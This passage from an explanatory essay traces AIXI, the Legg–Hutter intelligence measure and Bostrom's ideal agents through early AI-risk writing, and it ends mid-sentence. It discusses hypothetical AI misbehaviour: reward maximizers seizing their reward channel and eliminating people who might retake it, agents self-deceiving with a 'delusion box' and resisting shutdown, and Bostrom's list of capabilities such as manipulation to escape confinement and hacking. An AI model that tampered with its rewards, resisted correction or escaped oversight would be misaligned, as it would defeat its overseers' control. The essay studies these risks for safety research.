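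Reward as the only goal drew objections too. Legg and Hutter pointed out that an environment can give reward for anything, from winning at chess to solving a puzzle, so a fixed aim of collecting reward covers almost any task. But the universe doesn't reward particular agents. Somebody or something has to interpret its state as good or bad, as the human nervous system does with pain. Legg and Hutter conceded that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment. They also conceded that the framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its rewards, since a perfect agent would give itself the maximum, which they likened to taking drugs.

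Legg and Hutter dealt with the problem by making the goal system part of the environment. This is acceptable for a board game run by a tester, but not for an agent that can tamper with the machinery behind its rewards, because the measure counts reward from wireheading like any other. The measure also doesn't cover goals that never appear in a reward signal, such as the goal of the robot in the first section, which cares about the dust itself.

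### The sampling test of 2011

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduced a practical test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Legg had by then moved to the new company DeepMind, and Joel Veness had led the work on MC-AIXI. They generated random programs, ran each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. Short programs come up more often, as in Solomonoff's prior, so the average needs no further weighting. Sampling programs this way also avoids the search for shortest programs. An earlier test, the C-test, had to run over two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

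Legg and Veness chose BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. At each step, the environment program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 computation steps in a single cycle, which removed about one in ten. They could not check whether a random program respects the cap on total reward, so they used trials of fixed length. They also ran every program twice, once with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

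Most of the tests used 10,000 sampled programs per agent. MC-AIXI got fewer because it needed far more computation. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a simple form of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much future reward each action brings in each situation.
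4. Q(λ), a version that also passes credit back to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ), a variant by Hutter and Legg that adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because its complex model took longer to learn. Legg and Veness tried to modify it to do well in short trials too, but did not succeed. Simulating more futures per decision consistently raised its score, while increasing its memory beyond a depth of 8 did not seem to raise it further, at least in trials of 50,000 steps.

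Legg and Veness also examined the environment programs that their random generator produced, almost 40% of which had ten symbols or fewer. To make scores more precise, the test sampled longer programs more often and adjusted the average to compensate, so only about 20% of the programs were that short when they tested HLQ(λ). Programs with fewer than five symbols did not make very interesting environments. By about 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to the researchers.

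The result is encouraging but limited. The researchers tested only six rather simple agents and no humans, and they checked the results only against their own ranking. Legg and Veness named the choice of reference machine as perhaps the most worrying problem. They had tried only BF, although small changes to it, such as a different number of symbols, left the results much the same. They were somewhat hopeful because the first machine they tried had worked.

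Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment. His results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI differed. He also found that changing the number of available actions had some effect, contrary to the original report. He judged the test reliable overall, though dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings. The differences between agents were small, and he suspected the environments were not yet complex enough to distinguish them.

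## How writers on AI risk used the ideal agent, 2008–2013

Before he worked on the sampling test, Legg had used the same theory to argue that superintelligent machines deserved serious attention. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) called AIXI a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent. Efforts to scale AIXI down had produced nothing close to the original, so he thought the theory had mainly been useful for studying the properties of such machines. In the last chapter, he asked whether anyone could build one and what would happen if they did.

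### Legg's argument from the definition

Legg argued only that nobody could rule out superintelligence, not that it would come. He reasoned that if the human brain is a machine, it is certainly not the most intelligent one possible. It weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, whereas a large supercomputer of the time could use 10 megawatts. Wires on a chip also carry signals about four million times faster than nerve fibres.

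He discussed several ways of building such a machine, including finding an efficient version of AIXI, simulating the brain, and using the Legg–Hutter measure to select which candidates survive in artificial evolution. He could not say how likely any of these was to work, but thought it was not obvious that they would all fail.

If one did work, Legg expected what the mathematician I. J. Good had in 1965 called an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Legg wanted people to prepare well in advance, because societies have usually settled the ethical questions about a technology only after it arrived, and some basic moral principles took centuries of debate.

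Legg's thesis ends with Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Legg thought this perhaps too pessimistic about human nature, but wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power. His definition of intelligence implied that such a machine could achieve "a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter had distilled nearly the same sentence from psychologists' definitions, but here it supports an argument about power. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then a far more intelligent machine is far more powerful, and the definition leaves open which goals it will have. But the formal measure sets no limit on thinking time, so a high score doesn't guarantee power in the real world. Showing that a machine would have such power requires a separate argument, which Legg only begins when he compares chips with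 nerve fibres.

Legg called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence perhaps the leading organization working on the safe development of powerful AI. The institute listed an article by Hutter among its core readings, and Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with it, was examining whether AIXI theory could help safety research.

### Yudkowsky's thought experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's main researcher, had been criticizing AIXI on mailing lists since at least 2003. One of his objections was that it cannot reflect on itself. AIXItl, for example, spends far longer on each step than it allows its candidate programs, so it can't include an exact copy of itself among them. Yudkowsky argued that this would hurt it in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.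 Two identical agents could do well by working out that they will choose alike, but AIXItl has no way to work this out.

Hutter had expected people to control AIXI through its rewards. Yudkowsky also objected to this, arguing that a sufficiently capable reward maximizer would take over the reward channel and would have reason to get rid of anyone who might take it back. In one popular version of this scenario, AIXI eliminates humanity and then puts a brick on the reward button. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter accepted the argument after discussions with people from the institute.

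Yudkowsky also objected to the boundary between agent and environment. According to the summary in LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI*, the hypotheses in Solomonoff induction treat the world as a mechanism that produces experiences, and only observations and actions can cross the boundary. But a computer running something like AIXItl would be part of the physical world it was trying to learn about, so its surroundings could damage or alter it without first sending it an observation. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head, because none of its hypotheses describe the head as the place where its thinking happens.

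These two objections are in tension, because an agent that takes over its reward button and defends it is dangerous, but one that can't see that it needs its own hardware may not last long enough to do so. Yudkowsky used AIXI to illustrate both problems, not to forecast what a particular machine would do. Yudkowsky (2015) later compared AIXI to a perfect rolling sphere in physics, an unrealistic case that a student has to understand before tackling harder ones. An exact formula was useful because people could argue, though still informally, about what followed from it, whereas a vague design can always be reinterpreted when somebody finds a flaw.

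### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, one of them from Legg's old institute IDSIA, made the argument about reward more exact. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they imagined a device between the world and the agent's senses, which they called a delusion box. Tape over a cleaning robot's dirt sensor is a crude example. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box. The world returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at any time without affecting the world outside.

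Ring and Orseau asked which ideal agents would use the box to deceive themselves. They defined four agents that learn and plan as AIXI does but differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. One of the four, the reinforcement-learning agent, is AIXI when it uses Solomonoff's prior.

| Agent | Source of its utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
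| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces the world's output with something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Mostly leaves it alone |

The reinforcement-learning agent's choice comes down to a short calculation. Let *P* be the probability it gives to having such a box, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than *P* per step, because the reward is then 1 whenever the box is real. Not using it is worth less than *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

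*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 per step has to be two-thirds sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 has to be about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already explored enough to be sure enough.

For the goal-seeking agent, every step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If the box can produce the right observations in 3 steps and honest work would take 10, the agent will cheat once *P* exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. A faster route to the same observations is enough to make it cheat, however worthwhile the goal was meant to be.

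The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it would make many mistakes while learning to predict the complicated real world, but it can predict a constant stream of zeros without mistakes. The knowledge-seeking agent has reason to avoid the box. It already knows what its own program will output, so it learns nothing about the world behind the box from watching that output. It has to look at the real observations to rule out more hypotheses.

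When the reinforcement-learning agent uses the box, it can alter the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it can still see the world and reason about it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world.

The second half of the paper gives a reason to doubt that a machine which has drugged itself in this way would be harmless. Ring and Orseau placed the agent's code inside the world, where the environment can read and rewrite it, while an imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs the code. They also defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its code remains unchanged. They then considered a case where the only thing that could replace the reinforcement-learning agent was a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. With the box supplying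 a reward of 1 at every step, the agent can lose reward only if something changes its code, so its best policy is the same as the survival agent's.

The other two self-deceiving agents face a conflict because they need information about threats, which the box shuts out. Ring and Orseau suggested that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, for example by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and only then turn to the box. This is a simple example of instrumental convergence, since the agent still has a reason to protect itself from anyone who might switch it off, even though its original task no longer matters.

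Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. The equivalence with the survival agent covers only the special case, although they thought it had wider meaning. Their strongest argument is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the delusion box. It needs no unusual assumptions, because a delusion box is another computable environment.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (2011) concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only agent the paper studies that behaves as its designers intended. That is a weak recommendation on safety grounds, because an agent that cares only about ruling out hypotheses has no reason to value people except as a source of information, and an experiment that harms them could be very informative.

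### Dewey's replacement for reward

The goal-seeking agent cheats because Ring and Orseau defined its goal in terms of observations, which the box can fake. At the same conference on artificial general intelligence, Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that the problem starts with making reward the goal.

Dewey began from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. If ultraintelligent agents repeatedly improve themselves, how well the future suits us will depend on their goals. He argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. People do not have that goal, so such agents will often act in ways that conflict with human goals.

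Suppose a company gives a machine a reward for every patient it cures. While the machine is weak, curing patients is the only way it can get the reward, so it behaves just like a machine whose goal is to make people well. Once it can reach the computer that issues the rewards, curing patients is only one way to get them, and probably not the best. More training with the same reward would not fix this, because it would only make the machine better at getting the reward.

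The alternative is to drop reward and have the agent maximize a utility function that its designers supply, as in the first section's example of a cleaning robot whose utility depended on the dust itself.

Nobody knows how to write down a utility function that covers everything people care about. Dewey therefore proposed agents he called value learners, which start out uncertain about which utility function is right and learn about it from experience. Their designers don't have to state the right function, but they must specify what counts as evidence about it. Bostrom later adapted the formulas for this agent in *Superintelligence*.

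Dewey's argument against reward maximizers is stronger than his case for value learners. An ideal reward maximizer values reward by definition, though whether machines trained with rewards become reward maximizers is an empirical question. With a value learner, the hard part is no longer specifying the utility function but specifying what counts as evidence about it. If designers count people's stated approval as evidence, for example, they have to specify how sincere approval differs from approval that the agent has extracted by flattery or threats. A mistake there could be as serious as a mistake in the utility function itself.

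### Armstrong's defence of orthogonality

Reward and utility can both be attached to almost any goal, so ideal agents seem to support the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used them this way in 2013. *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a slightly narrower version of the thesis, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!") and goals so complex that just consulting them would cripple the agent.

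Armstrong started with agents that need only be possible in theory. Any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and AIXI will maximize whatever signal it receives. So will AIXItl and the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Armstrong also described an agent that doesn't use reward, in which a vast computer outside the universe predicts the future and advises an obedient helper inside it. He concluded that the thesis seems true in this extreme, theoretical case.

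Armstrong then pointed out that these agents are either impossible or need absurd amounts of computation. To extend the argument to agents that could exist, he imagined an AIXI-like super-agent that has some goal and must design a physically possible AI to pursue the same goal. If the super-agent can succeed, such an AI can exist, even though the super-agent can't. Someone who denies the thesis must hold that the super-agent would fail, and that a human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and every incentive.

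This makes the thesis harder to deny but does not prove it. A critic who thinks that no efficient agent could have a certain goal can reply that the super-agent would look for such an agent and not find one. Armstrong accepted that his results did not prove the thesis for agents we could build, and for most of the paper he argued for that part without AIXI. He pointed out that human motives already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and that people will pursue almost any aim at gunpoint.

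His best argument about superhuman machines uses an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and does so accurately. If a human-level AI with some goal can ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, the pair acts as a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who rejects this must believe either that oracles are impossible or that their answers stop being useful when the asker has the wrong goal. The pair separates prediction from goals much as AIXI does, but neither part has to be perfect.

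Armstrong wrote that AIXI is more successful than any other agent, up to a finite constant. Solomonoff's predictor has roughly that kind of guarantee, but AIXI does not, as Hutter's example of heaven and hell shows. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Armstrong's claim, though, because a highly capable agent would support the thesis as well as a perfect one.

The other weakness matters more. If Ring and Orseau and Dewey were right, then the final goal of AIXI with a reward for making paperclips is the reward, and it would stop making paperclips as soon as it found a delusion box. AIXI therefore shows that one design can work with any reward signal, but not that it can have any goal. An agent that maximizes a utility function over states of the world fits the orthogonality thesis better. Armstrong observed that the thesis is trivially true for such an agent, because a designer can swap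 one function for another. He then moved on to designs without a separate utility function, such as neural networks, because the thesis is harder to defend for them.

### The common picture by 2013

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter was more cautious than Legg about what "intelligence explosion" means. He distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a computer runs a simulated society and its whole world a thousand times faster, outsiders see everything speed up, but the inhabitants notice no change and are no more intelligent than before. He also considered whether intelligence has an upper bound. On the Legg–Hutter scale it does, because no agent can score higher than AIXI. Nobody knows how far below that bound humans are, so it offers little reassurance.

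Legg's definition of intelligence was becoming the usual one among writers on AI risk. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used it in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a survey of the case for expecting an intelligence explosion. Armstrong defined an AI as an algorithm that can achieve goals in varied and general situations, and preferred to think of intelligence as efficiency. Defined like this, intelligence doesn't require consciousness, human feelings or good goals. A reader who thinks wisdom or moral insight is part of intelligence will find the orthogonality thesis much less obvious.

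These writers also came to treat the goal as a separate component, and increasingly as a utility function rather than a reward. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) set reinforcement-learning agents aside in a note that cites Dewey as well as Ring and Orseau. They wrote that such an agent might hijack its own reward, and might never become superintelligent because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. They instead considered a future AI whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs.

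Not everyone thought this solved wireheading. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* surveyed the proposed remedies in 2013. It concluded that the problem remained unsolved for rational, self-improving machines above a certain level of ability, although many people believed that such machines would leave their own goals alone.

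## The perfect Bayesian agent in Superintelligence (2014)

Bostrom also pictured a machine with a separate utility function, and he described its ideal form in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, in the middle of a short history of AI. Many early programs relied on exhaustive search, and Bostrom used an example on page 6 to show how quickly a "combinatorial explosion" makes that hopeless. In a logical system with five axioms and one rule of inference, a program can find a five-line proof by checking 3,125 combinations, but it would have to check about 8.9 × 10^34 to find a fifty-line proof.

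Later methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms looked like rivals, but by Bostrom's account theorists came to see many of them as special cases within a common mathematical framework, each with its own compromise between speed, memory and built-in assumptions. On page 9 he named the ideal behind these compromises, the perfect Bayesian agent, which makes "probabilistically optimal use of available information". No physical computer could run it, so he suggested viewing AI as a search for shortcuts that give up some optimality or generality but still perform well where it matters. This view interprets the methods after the fact, since neural networks were inspired by the brain and genetic algorithms by evolution.

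Bostrom's example of a shortcut is the Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which facts depend directly on which others. A complete table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no facts has over a million entries. If each fact depends directly on at most two others, 80 numbers are enough. These give the same probabilities as the full table if the diagram is right, but an agent with a wrong diagram will draw wrong conclusions.

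### Box 1, step by step

Bostrom constructs the agent step by step in Box 1, on pages 10 and 11. (The 2016 paperback has the same wording on pages 12 and 13.) The agent starts with a probability for every possible world, meaning every fully detailed way the world could turn out. Simpler worlds get higher probabilities. The programmers can also build in background knowledge.

When the agent makes an observation, it sets the probability of every world that conflicts with the observation to zero and rescales the rest. Bostrom compared probability to sand on a large sheet of paper. Each possible world has its own area, simpler worlds have larger areas, and the sand starts out evenly thick. When an observation rules out some worlds, the agent removes the sand from their areas and spreads it evenly over the areas that remain.

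Suppose the cleaning robot whose utility depends on the dust itself considers three arrangements of dust in a two-room house and assigns them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If its camera rules out the first arrangement, the probabilities of the other two rise to 75% and 25%, still a ratio of 3 to 1. In Box 1, evidence can eliminate a simple world, but it can never make a surviving simple world less probable than a surviving complex one.

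The agent that learned about levers in the first section needed to know the probability of each payout under each hypothesis. Box 1 has no such probabilities, because a fully specified world is either consistent with an observation or not. In Box 1, an agent that expects a lever to pay out three times in four assigns three-quarters of its probability to worlds where the next pull pays out.

This is only a rule for learning. To turn it into an agent, Bostrom added a utility function over possible worlds and a rule for choosing. The agent lists its possible actions, works out how probable each world would be if it took a given action, and adds up the utilities weighted by those probabilities. A note on page 263 gives the formula:

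EU(*a*) = Σ U(*w*) × P(*w* | *a*), summed over all possible worlds *w*

EU(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*. The agent takes the action with the highest value and picks at random if several tie.

Suppose the robot has time to clean one room, and its utility is the number of grams of dust it removes. In the arrangement with 75% of the sand, the kitchen has 4 grams of dust and the hall has 2. In the other, the kitchen is clean and the hall has 12 grams. Cleaning the kitchen has an expected utility of 3 and cleaning the hall has 4.5, so the robot cleans the hall, although the kitchen is probably dustier.

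### The prior in note 30

Bostrom does not define "simpler" in Box 1, though he mentions Kolmogorov complexity as one way to define it. Note 30, on pages 262 and 263, gives the formulas for Kolmogorov complexity and for the universal prior, which he called the "Solomonoff" probability, and cites Hutter's 2005 book.

Bostrom presented the rest of the agent as essentially the same ideal that was in broad use in AI, epistemology, philosophy of science, economics and statistics, rather than as Hutter's. He cited textbooks for this ideal.

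The book's index has no entry for AIXI, Hutter or Legg, but on page ix Bostrom thanks Hutter and Legg for discussions. He also thanks Dewey and Nick Hay for especially detailed comments. Hay was the doctoral student who had been studying whether AIXI theory could help safety research.

In the note, the string *x* in these formulas describes an entire world, whereas in Solomonoff's theory it is the record of what the predictor has seen, and the programs are hypotheses about where that record came from. An agent with the note's prior has to work out where it is in each world before it can check that world against its observations. If a world contains a million identical robots, the agent must somehow decide which robot's camera is its own. Bostrom wrote in note 29 that he was leaving out technical details. On page 225, he listed reasoning of this kind, which he called anthropics, among the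 areas where an AI's starting assumptions could prove pivotal.

On the same pages, Bostrom explained how a prior can go wrong. If it gives zero probability to an infinite universe, the AI will reject every theory that implies one, whatever astronomers observe. The Kolmogorov prior gives zero probability to a universe that no Turing machine could compute, and he thought the consequences would be poorly understood if ours were such a universe. He did not mention the oddity that a computable universe could not contain the ideal agent itself, because this prior makes the agent's own calculations uncomputable.

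Bostrom was not very worried about less extreme differences between priors, writing on page 227 that a wide range of them would plausibly lead a superintelligence to very similar conclusions, given a realistic amount of data. This is partly supported by arithmetic. If two agents' starting odds between two hypotheses differ by a factor of about a thousand, ten observations that are each twice as likely under the true hypothesis make up the difference. But two hypotheses can make the same predictions about everything the agent has observed and differ only about what would happen if it pressed a button that nobody has pressed. In that case, more observations of the same kind leave the odds unchanged. Hutter ran into the same problem with AIXI, which may never get evidence about the actions it doesn't take.

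### How the agent differs from AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in actions and send back observations and rewards. The hypotheses in Box 1 are complete worlds, each of which already includes what the agent does. The agent therefore treats its own action as further evidence about which world it is in.

This can lead to strange choices. Suppose the cleaning robot believes that robots with failing batteries tend to choose the hall, even though cleaning the hall doesn't harm the battery. Choosing the hall would then be evidence that its own battery is failing, and if the robot cares enough about the battery, it will clean the kitchen to avoid that bad news. In AIXI, only the environment's responses change the weights of the hypotheses, not the agent's own actions.

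Philosophers call the rule in Box 1 evidential decision theory, and they disagree about whether it is correct. Bostrom did not recommend it for a real machine. He thought the risk of an irrecoverable mistake was larger with decision theories than with priors, since an AI that starts with a sufficiently bad decision theory may never see a reason to switch (p. 227). For example, an agent known to refuse blackmail may deter blackmailers, but an agent that gives in is too late to change once it has received a credible threat.

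AIXI maximizes a reward that arrives as an input, while the agent in Box 1 maximizes a utility function over worlds, like the robot that cares about the dust itself. Somebody therefore has to define the utility function for every possible world. This is difficult because, while a number labelled "reward" is easy to find in AIXI's input, dust is much harder to find in the output of an arbitrary program, which might describe the house as atoms, as fields or in terms unknown to physicists. Bostrom recognized a version of this problem in a note on page 280, where he wrote that an agent which changes its basic picture of the world might have to translate its goals into the new one.

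The agents also treat their own future choices differently. AIXI works backwards from the last step and assumes that it will make the best choice at every later step. The agent in Box 1 makes a single choice at each time step. It still takes the long term into account, because a possible world includes the whole future, but that future includes its own later actions, so it has to predict them.

The two levers from the first section show what difference this makes. The left lever always pays 6 coins, and the right lever either always pays 10 or always pays nothing, with equal probability. An agent with two pulls that plans as AIXI does will try the right lever first, for an expected total of 13. Suppose instead that the agent in Box 1 expects to make its second pull at random. Starting with the right lever is then worth only 10.5, because the agent does not expect to use what it learns, and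 starting with the left is worth 11.5. It will explore only if it thinks it has a better than 75% chance of choosing the better lever on the second pull, given what it knows by then. Box 1 allows a designer to remove this difference, either by letting the agent choose among whole policies instead of single actions or by building in knowledge of its own decision rule.

Hutter's agent also starts with less knowledge than Bostrom's. *AIXIjs*, an introduction to AIXI on Hutter's website, describes the theory as an attempt to find out what would be rational with minimal assumptions about the environment and unlimited computation. Bostrom lets the programmers put in whatever they know, which could spare the agent a great deal of learning but also lets them build in a mistake.

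### Intractable and uncomputable

Bostrom was clear that nobody can build this agent, because the necessary calculations are "computationally intractable" (p. 11). He attributed this to the same combinatorial explosion that defeated the early programs. To illustrate the problem, he imagined worlds that contain nothing but one monitor in empty space. Its screen is a square of a million pixels, and each pixel stays either on or off for ever. That gives 2^1,000,000 possible worlds, or about 10^301,030, which by his account is more than the number of computations that will ever happen in the observable universe.

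Bostrom's other figures support this. In a note on page 278, he estimated that a computer running on 10^26 watts, roughly the output of a star, could erase about 10^47 bits per second. If 10^25 such computers ran for 10^25 seconds, far longer than the universe has existed, they would erase 10^97 bits. Even a ten-by-ten-pixel monitor has about 10^30 states. China's Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer when he was finishing the book, would have needed over a million years to list them at one state per operation.

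But a large number of possible worlds does not by itself make a calculation intractable. If each of the monitor's million pixels is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the others, the expected number of pixels that are on is 500,000. A computer can find this with a million additions, without listing any complete state. MC-AIXI similarly averages over an enormous number of prediction rules without going through them one by one. The monitor example shows that listing every state is infeasible. The agent as a whole is intractable because its prior and utility function can take any form, so no such shortcut is guaranteed.

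Bostrom described the ideal agent as too demanding for any physical computer, intractable and physically unrealizable. These descriptions are compatible with a computer of unlimited size and speed being able to run the agent. They are accurate if the agent has a computable prior, which Box 1 allows, but they understate the difficulty for the Solomonoff prior in note 30, the only prior he wrote out. A computer of unlimited size and speed could list every state of the monitor, but it could not calculate the exact Solomonoff probability of each one, because that probability is uncomputable.

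Leike and Hutter (2017) proved in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can keep revising its answer about what AIXI would do and always settle on the right one eventually. Such programs do exist for agents whose expected reward falls short of AIXI's by no more than a chosen small amount. The theorem does not automatically apply to the agent in Box 1, which chooses its actions by a different rule.

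Bostrom's main point still holds, because the agent is impossible to build either way. But uncomputability complicates his description of AI as a search for approximations. Someone approximating an intractable calculation can often work out how large the error might be. A chess program that has examined only some of the moves in an endgame, for example, can check its result against a complete database. With an uncomputable ideal, such a check is generally impossible, so a designer may have a good approximation and be unable to tell.

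### Two uses for an agent nobody can build

Bostrom argued on page 11 that ideals nobody can realize are worth studying because they give us a standard for judging practical approximations, and because we can sometimes work out what an optimal agent would do in a special case.

The perfect Bayesian agent is most useful as a standard when the best possible result is known. Veness and colleagues could measure how close MC-AIXI came to optimal play because most of their test problems were small enough that the best possible result was known. Nobody can make this measurement for a household robot or a trading program. The designer of such a system can still use the ideal to find certain kinds of mistake, such as ignoring relevant evidence or holding probabilities that contradict each other, but can't use it to measure how far the system falls short of optimal performance.

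Reasoning about special cases has been more successful. Ring and Orseau did not need to calculate any Solomonoff probabilities to work out when a reward maximizer would use a delusion box. Bostrom cited their paper in a note on wireheading, and in Chapter 12 he compared ideal agents, including one that learns which values to pursue. The index also lists pages 123 and 130 for the Bayesian agent, in passages about how an AI's goals might go wrong and about confining an AI.

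### What Bostrom meant by superintelligence

The perfect Bayesian agent is not part of the book's definition of superintelligence. On page 3, Bostrom described general intelligence as common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. On page 22, he tentatively defined a superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz doesn't qualify, because it is good only at chess. The definition does not specify how the machine works or whether it is conscious.

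Intelligence in the book's sense also does not require good judgment about what to want. In a note on page 279, Bostrom discussed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered such preferences irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be very intelligent in this sense, because he could be excellent at finding means to his ends.

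In a note on page 265, Bostrom wrote that Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and its formal versions, "can also be compared" with his own definition of superintelligence. He was more cautious here than with I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which he called "very similar" to his own. The caution is reasonable because Bostrom's definition sets a threshold relative to humans, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale. Bostrom's "domains of interest" are also domains that people care about, while the Legg–Hutter measure gives the most weight to environments with short programs.

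Bostrom also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about speed. One of his three forms of superintelligence is a mind that can do everything a human can, but much faster. On the Legg–Hutter measure, it would score the same as an ordinary human, because the environment waits for each action. In a note on pages 271 and 272, Bostrom pointed out that an average person with unlimited time and scrap paper could carry out any computation that a superintelligence could. He cared about what a system can achieve with finite memory and in a reasonable time. Legg and Hutter had called a requirement for such limits superfluous or wrong.

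### Why he set the measure aside

Chapter 6 is about what a superintelligence could do. Bostrom wrote on page 93 that a familiar scale would be convenient, and he considered IQ first. A human's IQ score is informative because people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to do well in school and in demanding jobs. But if a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do. It might even have less general intelligence than a normal adult and merely contain special-purpose programs for solving IQ questions.

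Bostrom then turned to recent attempts to measure the abilities of any information-processing system. The note on page 277 summarizes the Legg–Hutter measure in one sentence, citing Legg's thesis, and refers to other work by Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Hibbard. Bostrom thought such measures might become quite useful for science and for AI development if researchers could overcome the technical difficulties. He expected them to be of little use for his own purposes, because we could not learn from a superhuman score how well the machine could achieve practically important outcomes.

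Hutter had praised the measure two years earlier as formal and objective. Bostrom's complaint is compatible with that, because a score of 0.4 could be objective and still leave open whether the machine can design a vaccine or persuade people to release it from a laboratory.

Another drawback of the measure for this book, which Bostrom did not mention, is that it counts only reward. A brilliant planner that wants to count grains of sand and ignores the reward signal could score very low. The orthogonality thesis needs a notion of intelligence that applies to agents with any goal, so the Legg–Hutter measure suits it poorly unless somebody first replaces reward with each agent's own utility.

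Bostrom replaced the single score with a list of six tasks (p. 94). A system that is good enough at one of them has what he called the corresponding superpower:

| Superpower | Main skills | What it could make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research on improving minds | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition |
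| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Recruiting human helpers, or talking its way out of confinement |
| Hacking | Finding and using security flaws | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling new technology | Weapons, surveillance and space colonization |
| Economic productivity | Skills for many kinds of paid intellectual work | Wealth to buy influence and hardware |

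Bostrom expected a full superintelligence to have all six superpowers. A system with only some of them might acquire the rest, most directly by using intelligence amplification on itself. He was unsure whether a machine could have some of them for long without gaining the others.

The list is much more informative about danger than a score would be, because it consists of things that a machine might do to people. It is also less precise, since Bostrom set no threshold for being good enough. One note gives an idea of the scale he had in mind. A specialized AI that earned its owners several billion dollars a year would not have the economic productivity superpower, because its earnings would still be about ten thousand times smaller than the rest of the world economy (p. 277).

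An agent's superpowers also depend on what its rivals can do, whereas its Legg–Hutter score does not. Bostrom wrote on page 99 that an agent's ability to shape the future depends on how its capabilities compare with those of other agents. A machine that can break into any computer today may lose its hacking superpower if the defenders get a better machine.

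## From reward maximizer to value learner: the formulas in Chapter 12 of the book

A machine with such superpowers could help or harm people, depending on its goals. Chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* is about how programmers might give it good goals, which Bostrom called the value-loading problem. He imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness (p. 186). The AI's utility function should rank possible worlds by the happiness they contain, but programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. The programmer would have to define it, then define the words in the definition, and so on down to mathematical operations and memory addresses.

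Timing makes the problem harder, because an AI that is not yet intelligent may be unable to represent anything like happiness, and a superintelligent one may resist any change to its goals. Bostrom thought that programmers might hand-code a very simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, but that doing the same for a plausible human value looked hopeless.

In Box 10 (pp. 194–196), Bostrom gives formulas for a series of ideal agents, which is the closest the book comes to AIXI's equation. He credits Dewey for the framework in note 13 (p. 291) and names Hutter, Legg, Yudkowsky, Hay, Moshe Looks and Peter de Blanc as sources of background ideas.

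### The optimal reinforcement learner

The first agent, AI-RL, maximizes expected future reward. In slightly simplified notation, its action at step *k* is

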